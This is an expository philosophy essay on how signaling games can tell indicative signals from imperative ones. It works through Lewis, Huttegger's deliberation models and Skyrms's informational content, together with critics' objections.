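# Indicative and Imperative Content in Sender-Receiver Signaling Games

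## Signaling games and why their signals are ambiguous

A signaling game models communication between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees the state of the world but can only send a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act that affects them both. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the model in his book *Convention* (1969) to explain how a sound or light with no inherent meaning could acquire one by convention. Economists have since used related games to study job markets, and biologists have used them to study subjects ranging from alarm calls to bacteria.

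An indicative sentence, such as "The door is closed", describes how things are, while an imperative, such as "Close the door", tells someone what to do. Chen (2025) gives these examples in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* and points out that grammar distinguishes them, because the imperative lacks an explicit subject. The signals in Lewis's game have no grammar, so we have to classify them by their use. A signal is indicative if its content is that some state holds, and imperative if its content is that the receiver should perform some act. In the simplest version of the game, every signal that works fits both descriptions equally well. Lewis called such signals neutral.

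### The game with two states

Lewis began with a story about the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church watched the British army and hung one lantern in the steeple if it was coming by land and two if by sea. Paul Revere watched the steeple from the opposite shore and warned the countryside accordingly. Calcott, Griffiths and Pocheville remark in *Signals that make a Difference* that the opposite code would have worked just as well, as long as both men used it.

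In the basic game, a fair coin sets the state to s1 or s2. The sender sees the state and sends signal m1 or m2. The receiver sees the signal and performs act a1 or a2. Both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver performs a1 in s1 or a2 in s2, and 0 otherwise, so their interests never conflict and their only problem is coordination.

A sender rule maps states to signals, a receiver rule maps signals to acts, and there are four of each. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*, works out the average payoff for all sixteen pairs:

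| Sender rule | a1 on m1, a2 on m2 | a2 on m1, a1 on m2 | always a1 | always a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 in s1, m2 in s2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| m2 in s1, m1 in s2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always m1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| always m2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairs of sender and receiver rules earn the full payoff of 1. Lewis calls these pairs signaling systems. In the "straight" system, m1 goes with s1 and a1, and in the "crossed" system, it goes with s2 and a2. Both are strict Nash equilibria, so a player who changes rules while the other does not gets a lower payoff.

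The four pairs in the lower right corner of the table are also Nash equilibria, though not strict ones. The sender sends the same signal whatever the state, and the receiver does the same act whatever the signal. Because the receiver ignores the signal, the sender gains nothing by making it informative, and because the signal never varies, the receiver gains nothing by responding to it. The players can therefore stay at one of these pairs indefinitely, succeeding half the time by luck, with signals that carry no information. In the randomized versions, which game theorists call "babbling" equilibria, each player in effect flips a coin. All of these equilibria are fragile because a player can change rules without lowering their payoff. For example, a sender who switches from always sending m1 to always sending m2 still earns 1/2, and so has no incentive to switch back.

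### How players without a language get there

Lewis's players were rational agents who knew a great deal about each other. The sexton and Revere could meet and agree on a code. Such an agreement cannot explain how signals get meaning before anyone can talk, but Brian Skyrms, a philosopher of science, showed in the 1990s that the model does not need players who can do this. In *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four processes that can maintain a signaling system, ordered from the least to the most intelligence required: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of successful individuals, and rational choice.

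The standard model of evolution here is the replicator dynamics. Picture a large population in which each member follows some fixed rule. A rule that earns more than the population's average spreads, a rule that earns less shrinks, and the speed depends on the gap. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, writes it in one line:

dp(A)/dt = p(A) × [U(A) − U]

Here p(A) is the share of the population that follows rule A, U(A) is the average payoff to that rule, and U is the average payoff in the population.

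Suppose that every member of a population of senders and a separate population of receivers follows either the straight rule or the crossed one. Half the senders are straight, and so are 60% of the receivers. Straight senders then succeed 60% of the time and crossed senders 40%, for an average of 50%. The share of straight senders grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.05. The share of straight receivers doesn't change at first, because both receiver rules do equally well when senders are evenly split. Once more than half the senders are straight, straight receivers also do better, and each population's shift toward the straight rule reinforces the other's. If 60% of the receivers had been crossed instead, both populations would have moved to the crossed system. The outcome depends on a small initial imbalance, since nothing about m1 makes it especially suited to s1.

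In this smallest game, with equally likely states, almost every starting point leads to a signaling system. But when one state is likelier than the other, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) report in *Some dynamics of signaling games*, some populations end up with receivers who always perform the act suited to the likelier state. (If s2 occurs nine times in ten, always doing a2 already earns 0.9 on average, so signaling can add at most 0.1.) With three or more states, some populations get stuck using one signal for two states that call for different acts.

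Reinforcement learning needs only two individuals and some memory of what has worked. The usual way to picture it is with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked with signals, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. A player chooses by drawing a ball from the relevant urn and putting it back. After a win each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from, and after a loss nobody changes anything. Here is how four rounds might go:

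| Round | State | Signal drawn (chance) | Act drawn (chance) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | m1 (1/2) | a1 (1/2) | win: one more m1 in the sender's s1 urn, one more a1 in the receiver's m1 urn |
| 2 | s2 | m1 (1/2) | a1 (2/3) | loss: no change |
| 3 | s1 | m1 (2/3) | a1 (2/3) | win: the same two urns gain a ball each |
| 4 | s2 | m2 (1/2) | a2 (1/2) | win: one more m2 in the sender's s2 urn, one more a2 in the receiver's m2 urn |

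After the first win, the receiver leaned toward a1 on m1. So when the sender happened to use m1 for the other state in round 2, the players probably lost, and the sender did not form a habit of using m1 for that state. After round 4, their chance of winning the next round has risen from 50% to about 59%. Neither player has a plan or even needs to know that there is another player.

In *Learning to signal*, Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved that the share of rounds won under this process approaches 100% with probability 1. From these starting urns, each of the two signaling systems emerges with probability 1/2. The theorem covers only long-run behavior, but according to Skyrms, computer simulations show reasonably fast learning.

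### Measuring what a signal carries

The urns after round 4 are a handy case for three quantities that much of the later argument depends on.

The sender's s1 urn now holds three m1 balls and one m2 ball, and the s2 urn holds one m1 ball and two m2 balls. If the urns stayed fixed for 24 plays, 12 in each state, the sender would on average send m1 in 9 of the s1 plays and 4 of the s2 plays. Since 9 of those 13 m1 signals occur in s1, the conditional probability of s1 given m1, written P(s1 | m1), is 9/13, or about 0.69. Before the signal, the probability of s1 was 0.5.

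Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of −(0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the maximum for two possibilities. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. After the receiver sees m1, the states have probabilities 9/13 and 4/13, and the entropy is about 0.89 bits. After m2, it is about 0.85 bits.

Mutual information is how much learning one variable reduces the entropy of another, on average. The state's entropy starts at 1 bit. After a signal, it averages (13/24 × 0.89) + (11/24 × 0.85) = 0.87 bits, so the mutual information between signals and states is 0.13 bits.

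We can use the same calculation to find how much the signal reduces uncertainty about what the receiver will do. The receiver's urns again give about 0.13 bits. An onlooker who sees a signal between these half-trained players therefore learns roughly as much about what the receiver will do as about the state the sender observed.

High mutual information does not show that the players are succeeding or that the signal causes anything. Skyrms notes that if a straight sender meets a crossed receiver, both kinds of information are at their maximum, yet the receiver gets every act wrong. Calcott and colleagues imagine a sender that also produces an exact copy of its signal that reaches no receiver. The copy carries as much information about the act as the original does, because mutual information measures correlation and is the same in both directions.

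### One signal, two readings

Suppose the learning ends in the straight system. The sender sends m1 in s1 and only in s1, so P(s1 | m1) = 1. The receiver does a1 in response to m1 and only m1, so P(a1 | m1) = 1. The signals carry exactly 1 bit about the states and 1 bit about the acts. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives the information in each signal in two tables, one for states and one for acts, with identical entries.

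The signal m1 can mean "it is s1" or "do a1", and both readings fit everything the players do. One lantern in the steeple can mean that the British are coming by land or that Revere should raise the defenses against a land attack. The sexton and Revere behave the same way on either reading, and they have the same payoffs for keeping to their code.

One might hope that mistakes would settle it. Say the British come by sea, the sexton hangs one lantern, and Revere prepares for a land attack. On the first reading the sexton has made a false report; on the second he has given a bad order. Say instead that they come by land, one lantern hangs, and Revere prepares for the sea. Then Revere has either drawn a silly conclusion from a true report or disobeyed a good order. Both readings blame the sexton in the first case and Revere in the second, and the payoff table has a 0 for both men either way.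 (The idea of direction of fit, on which a sign and the world can disagree and one of them ought to give way, starts from failures like these, but it needs something more than the payoff table to say which.)

Each state has exactly one right act and each act is right in exactly one state, so in a signaling system a signal that singles out a state also singles out an act. Huttegger concludes that simple signaling games "do not have enough structure" for the distinction between indicative and imperative signals to be more than an interpretation. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, calls the evolved meanings "functionally ambiguous", hybrids of assertions and directives.

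The philosopher William Harms would accept this ambiguity as a feature of such signals. On his account they have "primitive content": a signal tracks some part of the environment and motivates a response to it, and there is no further fact about which of the two it means. This is quite plausible for a simple alarm cry. Huttegger accepts the description but argues that we can't stop there, because human sentences generally either indicate something or command something, not both. If signaling games are supposed to explain how meaning arises, a skeptic can fairly object that they leave out one of the most basic features of human language. Answering that objection requires a richer game in which the indicative and imperative readings differ.

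Writers have added the missing structure in different ways. Lewis asked whether the sender or the receiver has to deliberate for things to go well. Others look at what the signal carries information about. Suppose the right defense against a land attack also depended on the weather, which only Revere could see. One lantern would then identify the state but not the right act, which makes it look like a report. If instead the sexton could tell a dozen routes apart and hung a single lantern whenever the route called for a particular defense, the lantern would settle which defense to use without showing which route the attackers were taking, and it would look more like an order.

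Another approach is to identify which payoffs sustain the signal, meaning which successes keep sender and receiver from abandoning their rules. One can also change who holds the goal. Lewis's sender knows a fact about the world, but Planer and Godfrey-Smith point out that a sender may instead decide how to act and then send a sign so that the receiver can fit in with the decision. Such signs are more closely tied to expressing intentions and directing action than to describing.

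Finally, Chen looks at how languages mark the difference between indicatives and imperatives, and builds a game with two-part signals in which one part can become a marker of mood. Chen is responding to a complaint, attributed to Franke, that field linguists do not identify imperatives by checking which of the two speakers had to deliberate.

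## Lewis and Huttegger on who has to decide

Lewis distinguished indicative from imperative signals by which player has to deliberate. If the sender can signal without deliberating but the receiver must work out what to do, the signal is indicative, which Lewis calls a "signal-that". If the sender has to deliberate and the receiver should simply act, it is imperative, or a "signal-to". If both descriptions fit what the players do, it is neutral. *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* restates this test and turns it into a game in which deliberating is a move that can help or hurt.

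In *Convention* (p. 47), Lewis imagines a group of firms that each start the week by choosing a "contingency plan specifying what to do in every possible circumstance". Such a plan is a strategy in the game theorist's sense, and so are the sexton's rule and Revere's rule. If both men's plans are complete, each can follow his own by rote and neither has more to decide than the other, so the lantern signal is neutral between indicative and imperative. For the signal to be more indicative than imperative, or the reverse, one of the men must have something left to decide.

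Suppose Revere has agreed only to do whatever seems best once he knows the route. The sexton hangs his lanterns by a fixed rule and Revere decides how to respond, so the lanterns are a report. Now suppose the sexton has to weigh the route, the tide and the number of troops before choosing a defense, and Revere has promised to carry out whichever defense the lanterns stand for. Then the lanterns are an order. Huttegger's more everyday example is a doctor, who usually tells you what to do rather than what is wrong with you, because you couldn't work out the treatment from the diagnosis yourself. In his contrasting case, someone merely has a fact that you need for your own decision, and you want the fact rather than instructions.

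Huttegger uses "deliberation" for any mechanism that takes in information and eventually produces an output, so a cell that responds to a combination of chemical signals could count. What matters is which party acquires and processes the information. Deliberation in this sense can go wrong, and it comes in degrees. It does not require beliefs or desires, which is an advantage because an imperative then need not express anyone's wish that someone else do something.

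### A game in which deliberating is a move

Huttegger's first model keeps the simple game's two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and a1 is still the right act in s1 and a2 in s2. But each player now also chooses whether to deliberate, the sender before signaling and the receiver before acting. The players succeed in s1 only if the sender alone deliberates, and in s2 only if the receiver alone does.

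Chen illustrates this with predators. In s1 the danger is immediate, and a receiver who stops to think will be caught. In s2 the predator is near but not yet a threat, so the sender can just pass on the news and leave the receiver to pick a suitable tree to climb. Both players get the same payoffs, which Huttegger sets out as follows:

| State and sender's choice | Receiver deliberates, does a1 | Receiver does a1 at once | Receiver deliberates, does a2 | Receiver does a2 at once |
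|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, sender deliberates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s1, sender does not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, sender deliberates | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s2, sender does not | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Huttegger assigns a payoff of zero when the wrong person deliberates, even if the act is right, because these are expected payoffs. Deliberation can cause a fatal delay, and a player who lacks the necessary information may never reach a good decision. He assumes the chance of success in these cases is low enough to ignore.

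A sender rule now specifies, for each state, whether to deliberate and which signal to send. That makes four options per state and 4 × 4 = 16 rules. The receiver also has 16 rules, because there are four possible responses to each of the two signals.

The players can earn 1 in both states with the following pair of rules. In s1 the sender deliberates and sends m1, and the receiver does a1 at once. In s2 the sender sends m2 without deliberating, and the receiver deliberates and does a2. On Lewis's criterion m1 is imperative and m2 is indicative, so one code contains both kinds of signal.

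Neither player can change rules alone without earning less. If the sender stops deliberating in s1, nobody deliberates there and the average payoff falls to 1/2. If the sender uses m2 in s1, the receiver deliberates and does the wrong act. If the receiver starts deliberating on m1, both players deliberate, and again they earn nothing in s1. The same reasoning applies to s2. This pair of rules is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, as is the pair that swaps m1 and m2 throughout.

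Huttegger counts 54 equilibria in pure strategies, and these two are the only strict ones. We can work out from the payoff table that 36 of the other 52 earn 1/2 on average and 16 earn nothing. In one of these 16, the sender deliberates only in s2, which is the wrong way round, and the receiver always does a2 at once. They never succeed, but neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

With so many bad equilibria, we might expect populations to get stuck in them often. In Huttegger's simulations none did. Every run ended at one of the two strict equilibria, with about half the runs going to each. The simulations used a version of the replicator dynamics that moves in steps:

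new share of a rule = old share × (c + payoff to the rule) / (c + average payoff)

Here c is a background level of fitness that everybody has whatever happens in the game. If c is 1 and the average payoff is 0.25, a rule that has a 10% share and earns 0.75 will have a share of 0.10 × 1.75/1.25, or 14%, in the next step. Huttegger applied this formula to separate populations of senders and receivers.

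### The convergence theorem

Simulations can miss rare outcomes, so Huttegger also proved a theorem about the continuous version of the process. It covers two-state games of this kind in which each state has exactly one best division of deliberation between the players. If the two states are equally likely and every rule is present at the start, almost every starting point leads to a strict Nash equilibrium. Exceptions can exist, but together they have zero volume in the space of possible populations. In the first model, the two strict equilibria attract equally large sets of starting points, because swapping the names of the signals turns one equilibrium into the other.

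The proof depends on sender and receiver always getting the same payoff. In such a game, evolution raises the average payoff until the population comes to rest, so it can't cycle. The strict equilibria are isolated local maxima of average payoff, and populations that start close to one evolve toward it. The other rest points are unstable or reachable only from exceptional starting points. For instance, if some senders or receivers in a population at rest deliberate at the wrong times, replacing even a few of them with copies that send the same signals or do the same acts but deliberate at the right times moves the population away from rest.

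Huttegger requires the states to be equally likely because otherwise, even in the simple game, receivers can settle on the act suited to the likelier state and ignore the signals. The same thing could happen here. Suppose that senders deliberate in the right state and use m1 a little more often in s1 than in s2. If the states are equally likely, receivers already gain by answering m1 with a1. But if s2 is nine times as common as s1, they gain from that response only once senders are more than nine times as likely to use m1 in s1 as in s2. Until then, receivers do better by treating every signal as a sign of s2. So the theorem does not show that reports and orders will emerge whenever it would be useful to have both.

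### Partial credit for the wrong division of labor

In the first model, the players must coordinate perfectly on who deliberates. Huttegger relaxes this requirement in a second model. If the receiver deliberates in s1 instead of the sender and still does a1, both players earn 1/2, since they may be lucky. They also earn 1/2 in s2 if the sender deliberates and the receiver does a2 immediately. They still earn nothing when both deliberate or neither does.

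This game has 28 equilibria in pure strategies, and Huttegger lists six of them as strict. Two are the equilibria from the first model, and about 40% of the simulation runs ended at each. In two others the receiver always deliberates and the sender never does, and in the last two the sender always deliberates and the receiver never does. The players earn 3/4 on average in each of these four, and about 5% of the runs ended at each. In all six the players match signals to states and acts perfectly, so the equilibria differ only in which signal goes with which state and in who deliberates.

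Huttegger's list of six strict equilibria, however, omits two. Suppose the receiver alone deliberates in s1 and the sender alone deliberates in s2. This is the worse division in both states, but the players still earn 1/2 each time. If one of them changes whether to deliberate in either state, then both deliberate there or neither does, and the payoff in that state drops to 0. Changing a signal or an act also lowers their payoff. So this pair of rules is a strict equilibrium, and so is the same pair with the signals swapped. Huttegger's third theorem should therefore list eight stable outcomes instead of six, but the result that almost every starting point leads to some strict equilibrium still holds. The percentages he reports add up to about 100, so few if any of his runs can have ended at the two missing equilibria.

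Applying Lewis's criterion to all eight gives a fuller picture of the model:

| Who deliberates in s1 | Who deliberates in s2 | Average payoff | Signal for s1 | Signal for s2 | Share of runs, both labelings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sender | receiver | 1 | imperative | indicative | about 80% |
| receiver | receiver | 3/4 | indicative | indicative | about 10% |
| sender | sender | 3/4 | imperative | imperative | about 10% |
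| receiver | sender | 1/2 | indicative | imperative | not reported |

In the first model, the payoffs make the signal for s1 an order in any successful code. In the second model, the same signal, sent in the same state and followed by the same act, can be an order in one population and a report in another, depending partly on where each population started. I think this makes the second model more interesting, because mood becomes partly a matter of convention.

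How much it matters who deliberates depends on the size of the partial payoff, p. The best equilibria always earn 1, those in which the same player always deliberates earn (1 + p)/2, and those with the worse division in both states earn p. When p is 0, the game is the same as in the first model. As p approaches 1, who deliberates becomes as arbitrary as which lantern stands for which route, and Huttegger accepts that the distinction between reports and orders then loses importance. If deliberation has no effect on payoffs, the game reduces to the simple one and the distinction disappears.

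### Does the model explain the difference or assume it?

An obvious objection is that Huttegger builds the answer into the payoffs by stipulating that the sender should deliberate in s1 and the receiver in s2. Evolution then produces players who do so, which is a real result about coordination, since they could have become stuck in dozens of other ways. But the model doesn't explain why one state calls for an order and the other for a report.

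Deliberation affects the game only through the payoffs. Suppose the players instead choose whether to wear a hat, and succeed in s1 only if the sender alone wears one and in s2 only if the receiver alone does. Every equilibrium and theorem would be the same, but nobody would conclude that wearing a hat turns a signal into an order. The interpretation depends on the story that the players are deliberating, and Huttegger does not model deliberation itself. He acknowledges that more advanced models should make its effects explicit.

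To derive the payoffs, we would need to know how much time the players have and who has access to the relevant facts. Suppose deliberating takes a minute and the predator arrives in ninety seconds. If both players deliberate, they are too late, and if neither does, nobody has worked out how to escape. The time limit explains why exactly one of them should deliberate, but which one depends on what each can see. The sender might have the better view of the predator, or the receiver the better view of the trees. In Huttegger's game the sender sees the whole state and the receiver sees only the signal, so the players have no such difference to exploit.

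The game is also stricter than Lewis's criterion, which it formalizes. Under that criterion, the sender of an indicative does not *have* to deliberate, but in the first model a sender who deliberates in s2 forfeits the payoff. A scout may think hard about whether distant shapes are soldiers, then send a general a message that the general must also think hard about. That message is still a report. Huttegger's remark that directness comes in degrees allows for such cases, but his payoffs rule them out.

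### Zollman's objection

The philosopher Kevin Zollman raised a different problem in 2011. According to Chen, Zollman holds that an indicative should carry perfect information about the state but not about the act, and an imperative the reverse. Huttegger's successful signals carry perfect information about both, as do the signals in the signaling systems of the simple game. So do the signals in all eight strict equilibria of the second model, even though Lewis's criterion classifies them in four different ways.

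Huttegger could answer that an order is still an order even if an onlooker can work out what prompted it. If a captain gives the order to abandon ship only when the ship is sinking, the order carries perfect information about the ship, but the crew still has to obey it rather than think it over. On this view, the division of labor between captain and crew makes it an order, and an informational asymmetry is at most a common side effect.

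This answer works better for orders than for reports. If m2 always leads to a2, it is hard to see what the receiver is deliberating about. A receiver who is really deciding should sometimes respond to the same report differently, depending on what else they know. Chen's story about choosing a tree suggests a repair. Suppose a2 is climbing a tree, and there are two trees, each the better choice half the time, but only the receiver can see which is better. Then m2 settles that the receiver will climb but leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which tree. The receiver now has something to decide, and the signal carries less than perfect information about the act, as Zollman wanted. But the repair adds a fact that only the receiver can see, so it brings the deliberation criterion closer to the informational one and does not show that the deliberation criterion can work independently.

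A cry of "Help!" raises a similar problem about what counts as an act. It seems to be an imperative, but the person who hears it often has to work out what to do. Huttegger replies that either the right response is already clear, or the cry calls for the hearer to start deliberating, which the hearer can do without deliberating first. The second half of this reply may apply too widely, because we could redescribe almost any report as an order to start thinking about the facts it conveys. Huttegger suggests that the vervet monkey's snake alarm is indicative, because monkeys that hear it stand up, look around and then decide what to do. By the reasoning he applies to "Help!", it could equally be an order to stand up and look around. To classify such signals by this criterion, we first have to decide where the act ends and the next decision begins.

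### Franke's objection and the animal cases

In *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, Franke argues that models should use the criteria by which linguists distinguish types of clause across languages, because field linguists do not identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated. In English, "Close the door" is imperative whether the speaker says it on impulse or after deliberating. "The door is open" is indicative even if the speaker has already decided that you should close it and expects you to do so. Lewis's criterion seems to classify this second remark as an order, which may correctly describe how the speaker is using it but gets its grammatical mood wrong.

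Huttegger can reply that his account is meant to cover more than human language. His examples include the alarm calls of ground squirrels, which seem to depend more on how urgently the others must react than on the kind of predator, and a chimpanzee whose drumming on trees directed his group's travel. These signals have no clause types to compare, but a test based on who processes the information can still apply to them. Huttegger also deliberately avoids assuming that signals have the structure of sentences.

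The reply works well for animals, but it is less convincing for the model's other purpose, which was to answer the skeptic who says that signaling games miss a basic feature of human language. Chen points out that Huttegger's two signals differ in their associated states and acts as well as in mood, so the model contains no pair like "The door is closed" and "Close the door", which share a subject matter. Even for animals, the criterion is hard to apply. Observers can time a receiver's response, but a receiver may decide quickly or respond slowly without deciding.

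## Skyrms on signals that inform about states and acts

If it is so hard to tell which player decides, perhaps a simple signal can be both a report and an order. The neutrality that Lewis noticed would then be a feature of such signals rather than a gap in the model. Harms and the philosopher Ruth Millikan reached this view by thinking about how signs evolve, while Skyrms reached a quantitative version of it through information theory.

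Harms's primitive content belongs to a pair of dispositions, the sender's to produce a signal and the receiver's to act on it. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) explains that the dispositions have this content once evolution or learning has stabilized them. *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information* (Mann, 2018) finds primitive content in engineering too. An encoded message is an instruction for recovering the original text or, equivalently, information about what the text was. A telegraph clerk who hears three dots can think "the letter was S" or "write S", and writes the same telegram either way.

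Millikan proposed in 1995 that the simplest signs describe and direct at once. She called them "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call both informs them that there is food beside her and makes them run to her. Millikan also claimed that such signs are more primitive than pure descriptions and pure commands, not a combination of the two. An animal has to combine a pure description with a goal before it can act, and it needs facts about how to carry out a pure command. Chicks that just run toward the call need neither the goal nor the facts. If she is right, pure descriptions and pure commands should appear only in animals that can do more with a signal than respond to it.

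### Two vectors for one signal

For Skyrms, a signal carries information about anything whose probability is different once we know that the sender has sent it. It carries information about states because of the sender's rule and about acts because of the receiver's. In the finished version of *Signals* (2010), he defines the informational content of a signal m as a vector, or list, with one entry for each state:

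⟨ log₂ [P(s1 | m) / P(s1)], log₂ [P(s2 | m) / P(s2)], … ⟩

An entry of 1 means the signal doubles the probability of that state, −1 means the signal halves it, and 0 means no change. If the signal rules the state out, the entry is −∞. The act vector is defined the same way, with acts in place of states, where P(a1) is how often the receiver does a1 overall.

The quantity of information in the signal is the average of the entries, weighted by the new probabilities:

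Σ P(s | m) log₂ [P(s | m) / P(s)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A state with an entry of −∞ has a weight of 0 and adds nothing. The divergence's average over all the signals equals the mutual information from the first section. The vector also shows which states have become more likely. Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, works through an example from Skyrms in which one signal changes the probabilities of two equally likely states to 0.9 and 0.1, and another changes them to 0.1 and 0.9. The signals' vectors are (0.85, −2.32) and (−2.32, 0.85), so their contents differ, but each signal carries 0.53 bits.

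In a signaling system of the basic game, m1 raises the probability of s1 from 0.5 to 1 and lowers that of s2 to 0, so its state vector is (1, −∞). It does the same to a1 and a2, so its act vector is also (1, −∞). Now keep the sender as it is but make the receiver less reliable, so that it does a1 with probability 0.75 after m1 and 0.25 after m2. The state vector can't change, because it doesn't depend on the receiver. The receiver still does a1 half the time overall, so m1 raises the probability of a1 from 0.5 to 0.75 and halves that of a2. The act vector is (0.58, −1), and the quantity is (0.75 × 0.58) − (0.25 × 1), or 0.19 bits. The table adds a receiver that always does the wrong act:

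| Receiver's rule | State vector of m1 | Bits about the state | Act vector of m1 | Bits about the act | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 on m1, a2 on m2 | (1, −∞) | 1 | (1, −∞) | 1 | 1 |
| a1 with probability 0.75 on m1, 0.25 on m2 | (1, −∞) | 1 | (0.58, −1) | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| a2 on m1, a1 on m2 | (1, −∞) | 1 | (−∞, 1) | 1 | 0 |

These definitions provide the best argument for the both-at-once view. If the signals carried no information about the state, the receiver could do no better by responding to them than by ignoring them. If they carried no information about the act, they would make no difference to what the receiver did. So wherever signaling improves the players' payoffs, the signals must carry some information of both kinds. This holds for bacteria as much as for people, and it doesn't require us to decide which player deliberated.

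The view also allows for differences of degree, as the second row shows. But that receiver is making mistakes and would earn more by always doing a1 after m1, so learning or evolution would tend to remove the difference. Without an element of chance, a signal may carry the same amount of information about states and acts. Skyrms describes a game with three states but only two signals and two acts, in which a1 is right for s1, a2 is right for s3, and either act earns something in s2. If a1 earns more in s2, the players do best to use m1 for both s1 and s2. With equally likely states, m1 then has the state vector (0.58, 0.58, −∞) and the act vector (0.58, −∞). It carries 0.58 bits about each, even though it leaves two states possible and determines the act.

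### When the receiver gets everything wrong

As the mismatched players in the last row of the table show, the vectors can't tell us which signals are working.

Skyrms's answer is to distinguish carrying information from transmitting it. Players transmit perfect information about the state perfectly only if the receiver acts just as it would have done had it seen the state for itself. Since the players in Lewis's game have the same interests, Skyrms can say this without mentioning what either of them intends or understands. This is a good answer, but it brings in the payoffs, because we can't know how the receiver would act on seeing s1 without knowing which act pays in s1. (Shea and colleagues go further and define a second kind of content by the payoffs that keep a signal in use.)

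### What the receiver needs to know

Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, objects that a receiver has no use for contents of this kind, because to choose an act it needs to know how the world probably is, not how far the probabilities have moved.

For example, suppose there are three states and a signal has the vector (1, 0, −∞). If the states start with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the signal changes them to 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the receiver should prepare for s1. If they start at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a signal with the same vector changes them to 0.2, 0.8 and 0, so the receiver should prepare for s2. The two signals have the same content by Skyrms's definition, but the receiver should choose different acts in response.

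Godfrey-Smith instead treats the new probabilities themselves as the content. He admits this has an awkward consequence. If it rains on half of all days, a forecast of a 50% chance of rain has a definite content even though it doesn't change the probabilities. He thinks this is acceptable as long as other possible forecasts would have changed them.

Skyrms's defenders have two replies. The first is that a receiver that already has the old probabilities can work out the new ones from the changes. Figdor appeals to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and uses signals about its errors to adjust its predictions. Predictive coding may be right about brains, but the receiver in a signaling game has no predictions to adjust. It has a rule for responding to signals, and how well that rule works depends on the new probabilities.

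The other reply comes from *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac, 2018), which cites work by Bullinaria and Levy on representing the meanings of words by how often they occur near other words. Vectors of probability changes did better than vectors of new probabilities on tests of meaning. However, the best-performing version kept only the positive entries and discarded the negative ones, which show what a signal rules out.

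Godfrey-Smith's complaint about the act vector matters more for the difference between reports and orders. He asks why a receiver would want to know how the probabilities of its own acts have changed. A British spy who knew the code could use the lanterns to predict what Revere would do, but Revere needs to know what to do. Godfrey-Smith thinks simple signals seem instead to have imperative content of the form "do X!".

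A receiver can also disobey an order, but the act vector cannot represent disobedience. The unreliable receiver in the table does a2 a quarter of the time after m1. If m1 is the order "do a1", those are lapses, but the act vector counts them as part of the content. The receiver in the last row always does a2 after m1, so it would never obey that order. Yet by the act vector, m1 means "do a2" and this receiver always obeys. A defender could say that the act vector only describes the signal's connection with behavior, as an outside observer would see it. But then it is a prediction, and we need a further reason to call it an order.

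### How a signal could be false

Reports have the same problem, since a signal that can't be false is hardly a report. Skyrms treats propositions as a special case of his vectors. A signal's propositional content is that the actual state is one of those the signal hasn't ruled out. In *Propositional content in signalling systems*, Birch imagines monkeys with four possible states: a nearby eagle, a leopard, a snake, or none of these. An alarm call with the vector (1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞) rules out the last two, so its propositional content is "eagle or leopard".

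This content would be false only if a monkey gave the call when there was a snake or no predator. But the probabilities are frequencies of actual use, so an entry of −∞ means that no monkey ever does this. A single call in response to a snake would replace that −∞ with a finite number, and the content would become "eagle, leopard or snake", which is true. Birch concludes that no signal can have false propositional content on Skyrms's account.

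Birch rejects a looser standard, on which a signal counts as ruling out a state if it makes the state very unlikely. His reasons come from the philosopher Fred Dretske. If a signal carries the information that p and the information that q, it should carry the information that p and q. But if the threshold is 99% certainty, two independent facts can each meet it while their conjunction, at about 98%, does not. The probability can also fall below the threshold when information passes along a chain of signals.

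On Skyrms's account, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises that of some other state. Godfrey-Smith argues that this is not the same as falsehood. In one of Skyrms's examples, with three equally likely states, the sender uses m1 in both s1 and s2. When the state is s1, m1 raises the probability of s2 from 1/3 to 1/2, so it counts as misinformation. But its content is "s1 or s2", which is true, and the sender has only withheld which of the two is actual. Godfrey-Smith suggests measuring how far a signal is from the truth by −log₂ of the probability it gives the actual state, which here is 1 bit. This measure gives degrees of inaccuracy but still doesn't separate true signals from false ones.

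Birch's own solution keeps the vectors but calculates them for a population that signals better than the actual one. In a "separating equilibrium", senders use a different signal for each state. A signal's propositional content is what its vector would leave possible at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's current behavior. Suppose that senders in the two-state game always use m1 in s1, but also use it 10% of the time in s2. The actual vector of m1 is (0.86, −2.46), which rules out neither state. At the nearest separating equilibrium, senders use m1 only in s1, so m1 means "s1", and one in eleven uses of m1 is false. Birch prefers this to treating false signals as malfunctions, because an animal that deceives others to its own advantage may be functioning well.

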